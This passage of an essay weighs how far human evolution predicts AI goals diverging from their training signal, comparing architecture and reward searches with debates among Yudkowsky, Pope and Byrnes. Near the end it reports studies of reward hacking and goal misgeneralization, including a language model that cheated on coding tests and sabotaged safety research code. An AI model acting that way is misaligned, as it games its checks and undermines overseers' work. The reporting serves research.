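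Machine searches also test their candidates under controlled conditions. All of AmoebaNet's networks trained on the same images, and the program scored them on the same 5,000 held-out ones. A forager's number of children, by contrast, depends on droughts, infections and accidents that have little to do with genes. Lenski's group gets similar control by growing evolved bacteria and their ancestors in the same flask.

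In many machine searches, offspring also inherit what their parent learned, which accounted for about two percentage points of accuracy in Real and colleagues' 2017 search. Human culture passes on only part of what parents learn.

The largest advantage of the newer searches is that a language model proposes the changes and supplies most of their content, as it did for AlphaEvolve's matrix result. This makes it hard to put program search on the same scale as evolution, where mutations involve no preparation. OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve, asks a model to modify a parent program in a single request, while agents in *AgenticEvolve* design and run experiments before they submit a program.

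### Where they are weaker

In most of the machine searches, the outer loop controls very little heritable material. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put the human genome at about 700 megabytes and estimate that at least 7% of it is under selection against harmful changes. At two bits per letter, that 7% holds 49 megabytes, enough for about 80 average books and four million times the capacity of an AmoebaNet genome.

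Peck and Waxman think this way of counting is unreliable, for a reason that also applies to machines. In their model, the effect of each letter can depend on all the others. In the most extreme version, a bacterium with five million letters would accumulate only about 17 beneficial mutations before any single change would make it worse. Every letter would then appear to be under selection, although selection had altered only one in 300,000. The naive count would be ten million bits of information, nearly all of them random.

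The same formula, the natural logarithm of the number of possible single changes, gives a pessimistic estimate for AmoebaNet. A design has 200 such changes, of which 140 replace an operation and 60 reconnect an input. A random design would improve only about five times before getting stuck if its parts interacted as strongly as in the extreme model. The real interactions were probably weaker, because mutations were still improving fitness late in one of Google's runs.

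Human genomes are also redundant in a simpler way. According to the LessWrong discussion, each group of three letters in a gene specifies one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal, so it holds at most 4.4 bits, not six. Some letters can change without affecting the body. These corrections reduce the human total but leave it far above 98 bits.

Machine searches are also short. No machine lineage in the second table goes through more than 450 steps of selection. That leaves little time for mutations that depend on each other to accumulate, so a search has to rely heavily on the parts its designers supplied.

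Most of these searches score candidates on one narrow task. This makes selection efficient, since none of it goes into resisting disease or finding a mate, but it also limits the traits selection can produce. AmoebaNet's score measured only how well a design learned to sort small images into ten classes. A forager's fitness depended on finding food, avoiding predators, raising children and getting along with neighbours, so selection could shape many different desires, although only a small part of it acted on each.

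### The drift threshold for 45 networks

In biology, random drift outweighs selection when an advantage is much smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. For the 45 image-generating networks, this threshold would be 1/90, or 1.1%. For the human lineage, with an effective size of 10,000, it is 0.005%. By this measure, human evolution could make use of advantages over 200 times smaller. Drift would also explain why populations of ten, with a threshold of 5%, sometimes did worse than random search in the experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues.

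The formula fits the networks only loosely because it counts two copies of each gene per individual, while a network carries one copy of its learning rates. For single copies, the formula becomes 1/N, or 2.2%.

It also assumes that individuals leave a random number of offspring, with a variance of about one. In the image experiment, 27 of the 45 networks always leave exactly one copy, nine leave two and nine leave none, so the variance is only 0.4. If the ranking were pure chance, the effective population size would be about 45 / 0.4, or 112, which is larger than the actual population, and the threshold for single copies would be 0.9%.

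But the ranking is not pure chance, because copies inherit their parent's weights. A network with very good weights can stay at the top for many rounds. If its descendants always ranked highest, they would fill all 45 places in eight rounds and spread its learning rates, even if those rates were mediocre. Since the networks cannot recombine, selection cannot separate good weights from bad settings. The effective population size for the learning rates can then be far below 45, and the threshold far above 2%.

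Another difficulty is that the threshold refers to an advantage in the number of copies, whereas researchers measure a score. When a program ranks its candidates, a tiny improvement in score can double a network's copies by moving it from tenth place to ninth, while a larger improvement that moves it from thirtieth to fifteenth can leave its number of copies unchanged in that round.

The length of the run also limits how small an improvement the search can detect. A setting that gives its carriers 0.5% more copies per round raises their odds by a factor of 2.7 over 200 rounds, and smaller advantages barely change the odds. Doubling the population without lengthening the run would therefore do little to help detect very small improvements. The human lineage had 250,000 generations, enough for an advantage of 0.005% to raise the odds by a factor of more than 200,000.

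## Does the divergence depend on scale?

A machine outer loop could be "strong enough" to reproduce the human case in the sense that it gives a learner goals at all, or in the sense that it keeps those goals close to fitness. People who call today's searches too small to worry about usually doubt that they can give a learner goals. There is little reason to believe that goals drift further from fitness as selection grows, though people who expect larger searches to bring larger problems seem to assume this.

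### Writing goals and keeping them close

Specifying a goal takes little selection if designers have already built the machinery that uses it. Singh and colleagues' search in the boxes world chose one reward function out of 54,000, which is less than 16 bits of selection, and the chosen function rewarded agents for opening boxes throughout their lives. Building the machinery is much harder. An animal that likes sugar needs a receptor on its tongue, a nerve that carries the signal, and a brain that learns from it. No search in the previous sections had to produce anything like that.

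In a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander (*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*), Yudkowsky guesses how much genetic information wires the human brain. He assumes that 90% of the human genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits. Those bits must encode all human drives, along with the learning rules and reflexes.

Even when evolutionary search is too weak to shape learners' goals, the learners still have some. Their reward values stay near where the designers set them or drift at random, as the taste for poison may have done in Kanagawa and Doya's small populations. The resulting divergence can also be large, although selection did not cause it.

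More selection also helps keep goals close to fitness. In the thirst world, where the best penalty was 0.04, a noisy search with few evaluations might settle on 0.02, while a larger one would get closer to 0.04. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an imaginary AI trained to collect achievements in Minecraft. If the game stays the same after training, anything in the system that works against the score will also show up during training, and more training can remove it. He compares this to humans having been hunter-gatherers for a million years instead of fifty thousand.

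But a reward that serves fitness better need not look more like fitness. The best reward for Singh and colleagues' bird gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, and a bigger search would have confirmed that. More selection can even do harm once the world changes. Rayo and Robson's forager gives its lineage's history a weight of 0.75, so it gathers for five hours when that history indicates six and today's signs indicate two. If a longer history of selection raised the weight to 0.95, the forager would gather for 5.8 hours, which is an improvement as long as the old conditions last. If the right answer then became two hours every day, the forager with the longer history would make the larger error.

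After such a change, only selection in the new environment can repair the goals, and the speed of that selection matters more than the total amount before the change. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene variant that makes them want children for their own sake, and that carriers have 10% more children when modern contraception is available. The variant would need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half the population. In the opening example of 100 networks, the best line took over half the places in six days. A machine loop that keeps running after a change could correct its learners far sooner than evolution, provided that its score reflects the problem.

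### What divergence requires

For a learner to end up like humans, four things have to be in place:

- **A heritable channel for goals.** Something that the outer loop passes on and varies must affect what the learner wants.
- **A learner that acts on those goals.**
- **Goals that only correlate with fitness.** A learner that wanted fitness itself, and knew how to get it, would not diverge.
- **A changed environment,** in which the correlation breaks.

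None of these is a number of candidates or generations. The table checks the main cases.

| Case | Channel for goals | Learner that acts on them | Goals only correlate with fitness | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lineage | Genes that build drives | Yes | Yes | Contraception, processed food |
| Google's architecture searches | None | No | No | Does not apply |
| Capture the Flag | 13 reward values, weights | Yes | Yes | New maps, but none that set points against victory |
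| Cleanup and Harvest | 14 reward numbers, weights | Yes | Yes, for each policy's own score | None reported |
| Evolutionary merging | The parents' weights | Yes, but it learns nothing new | Possibly, for traits the test misses | Everyday use |
| AlphaEvolve | None | No | No | Does not apply |
| DERL | Reward formulas | Yes | Yes | New household tasks, where the rewards still helped |
| Simulated foragers | 2 reward weights | Yes | Yes | None, because agents evolved afresh in each world |
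| Company research | Code, data, rewards, weights | Yes | Probably | Release to the public |

Even if the architecture searches had trained a billion networks, they would have had no way to evolve goals. The Capture the Flag experiment used a population of only 30, and the only thing it lacks is a test of whether an agent's goals diverge from winning, in which the agent must choose between points and winning.

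Company research is the only machine case that plausibly meets all four requirements, and it has very few generations.

### Is training like evolution or like growing up?

Byrnes and Pope both think that gradient descent resembles learning within a lifetime, so they think we can learn little about it from the human case. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes lists three conditions for AI development to resemble evolution. An automated outer algorithm would have to search for an inner one, do most of the design work, and produce something intelligent without further help from the outer algorithm. He expects the development of artificial general intelligence to meet at most two of these conditions. Searches over hyperparameters and architectures don't meet the second, because they adjust a few settings in a design that people wrote and understand.

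He expects this to continue for two reasons. Engineers built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by evolving body plans over many generations. He also thinks automated search suits things that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as image classifiers, whereas a single run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind it are fairly simple.

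AutoML-Zero is a partial counterexample, since it found gradient descent starting from elementary operations. But its candidates were tiny programs that took almost no compute to run, which fits Byrnes's argument. DERL challenges his picture more, because a program rather than an engineer chose the rewards for a language model. But people can still read the result, since a DERL formula fits on one line.

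Byrnes expects very difficult problems with the goals that systems learn, whichever approach people use to build them, and he says he has no idea which approach would be easier to make safe.

Pope's case is more optimistic. The essay containing his estimate of a billion brain updates per generation also circulates as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). In it, he objects to the usual description of humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. He argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because the same genome produces a different adult when it goes through a modern childhood instead of one on the savannah. On this view, contraception shows what happens when an old training recipe is reused in a new setting. It doesn't show that a finished model will change its aims when it receives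 new inputs.

This distinction also applies to the machine loops. Kanagawa and Doya's agents start with untrained networks and inherited rewards, so moving their descendants to a new world would repeat the human case. A Capture the Flag agent on a new map, by contrast, is an already trained network receiving new inputs. If a company used a reward formula evolved by an outer loop to train next year's model on different tasks, that would also repeat the human case, even if the search had tested only 128 formulas.

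Pope doubts that developers would ever build two loops as lopsided as evolution's, partly because of experimental results. For example, a method called Model Agnostic Meta Learning used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

The usual reply is that the problem can arise without two levels. Many different networks can score equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere, and selecting on scores alone cannot distinguish them. Pope's side answers that training is still more likely to produce some of these networks than others, and that a neural network's weights relate to its behaviour very differently from the way a genome relates to an organism's. Evolution's record is then a poor guide to which networks gradient descent tends to produce. That seems right,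 but it is a reason to be uncertain about what gradient descent produces, and it doesn't show that the result will be good.

### The case for any outer optimiser

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that selecting a system by its results does not determine what the system wants. Because ordinary training already selects by results, they think the example of human evolution applies directly to it, regardless of the size of any hyperparameter search.

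In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent" because both are local searches. The comparison has a mathematical basis. If a program makes tiny random changes and keeps those that raise the score, the average of many such steps points in the direction that gradient descent would take. But selection alters a compact set of instructions for growing a brain, while gradient descent alters the network's own connections.

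Yudkowsky accepts this difference. He tells Alexander that general AI will not come from evolving compact genomes, and that no training signal will make a huge network turn out like a person, who develops from 7.5 megabytes of wiring instructions and a childhood. He claims that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things, and he does not expect those to be what humans want.

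He also explains why evolved desires only correlate with fitness. It is easier for mutations to produce an animal that dislikes rotten food than one that wants to maximise its fitness and is born knowing how rotten food reduces it. This reason is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about evolution, their developers' intentions and much else before they are trained to pursue a goal, so gradient descent could attach a motive to a concept the model already has. But people have understood inclusive fitness for decades and hardly anyone has adopted it as a goal, so having the concept is not enough.

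The two sides are closest on what would make training safe. Yudkowsky thinks it could work for a system of no more than human-level ability under these conditions:

- the training environment exactly matches the one in which people use the system
- the score captures everything they want
- nothing the system does in training can harm its operators or the wider world

He believes that no known task that would protect the world from other AIs can meet these conditions. Pope is more hopeful. A common example of human divergence is the love of ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies that people came to like ice cream because eating it triggered reward, so the lesson for AI is not to reward bad actions. Developers can follow that advice only if they recognise bad actions during training, and much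 of the disagreement is about how far they can foresee them.

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist says that ancestral humans would have looked well aligned with fitness. The optimist replies that aliens watching those humans could have predicted that a technological civilisation would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. If she is right, a careful observer can foresee divergence, which would help developers whatever process caused it.

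A thought experiment from the same debate replaces evolution with an intelligent designer, who gives early humans a good learning algorithm and sensible drives, including pain when they are hurt and pleasure when they eat something sweet. She tests them on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. She would probably still be surprised by video games, diet drugs and astrology. This suggests that people on Byrnes's side of the argument should also expect AI systems to diverge if they run for a long time without correction.

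### Breeding, and whether humans diverged much

Selective breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, because trainers choose both what to reward and the environments in which a model learns. Dogs have become friendlier to people than wolves are, and strict selection quickly changed the behaviour of Belyaev's foxes. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would remain roughly loyal even as they began to surpass us. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that careful breeding for intelligence and friendliness would plausibly work until the animals were far beyond human ability.

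*The Selfish Machine* gives one reason the choice of comparison matters. People may expect superior minds to seek domination because they imagine alien species, which would probably have evolved by natural selection. Natural selection favours aggression whenever it increases fitness, but breeders can select against it.

Breeding can also produce unintended behavior. When experimenters selected insects for living in small groups, the insects began to eat larvae rather than breeding less. Selection had acted on the most readily available variation. A dog's loyalty is also a product of homes where people control the food and the doors, and nobody has observed what dogs would want if dogs had that control.

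Other critics deny that humans diverged much. They point to population growth, from fewer than ten million people before farming to about eight billion now. Most people want children, or at least want people like themselves to exist in the future, and the drives that look misaligned helped to build the civilisation that made this growth possible. A genome may also be unable to specify a goal as abstract as fitness, in which case selection did not fail at anything it could have done.

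However, the growth in numbers is weak evidence about people's goals. Much of it happened because fewer children died, and in most rich countries couples now have fewer than two children on average, although they could raise more. Whether this counts as failure depends on the standard, since humans have left many more descendants than other large apes but far fewer than they could have if they cared only about descendants.

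### Gradient descent without a population

Experiments on single networks are relevant to whether divergence needs an outer loop. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used gradient descent to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

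This is the same failure as in Hubinger and colleagues' toy example of a maze with red doors, but in a real trained network. More training on the same levels would not have helped, because running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward. But the agents missed the coin less often when the researchers placed it at random in a small share of the training levels.

Researchers at DeepMind found a similar failure in an agent that earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points.

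In Anthropic's paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pre-trained language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

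Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. The training corrected the model's behavior only in the situations it covered, as Yudkowsky's conditions would suggest.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated about as much as before, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The tasks and the reward were the same, so the drop came from how the instructions connected cheating with what the model had already learned, not from the amount of optimisation.

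These experiments show that goals can diverge from a training signal without anything as large as evolution. They are limited as evidence about outer loops, however. The Anthropic researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose vulnerable tasks, and a tendency to sabotage in tests may not amount to a stable goal. More importantly, humans have two gaps, one between fitness and the rewards that genes build, and another between those rewards and what a person comes to want. CoinRun and the Anthropic study concern only the second gap, because people wrote the rewards and no outer loop changed them.

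Kanagawa and Doya's simulation could test whether the first gap depends on scale. Researchers could evolve populations of about 150, 1,500 and 15,000 agents in the same world, then move newborn agents with the evolved rewards to a world with different food and measure how many offspring they leave. If the argument about selection is right, larger populations should have better-tuned rewards in the original world but no reliable advantage in the new one. A run with 150 agents takes at most 12 hours on one graphics processor. If time grows in proportion to population, the largest run would take up to about 1,200 hours, under 2% of the graphics-processor time the AmoebaNet search used.
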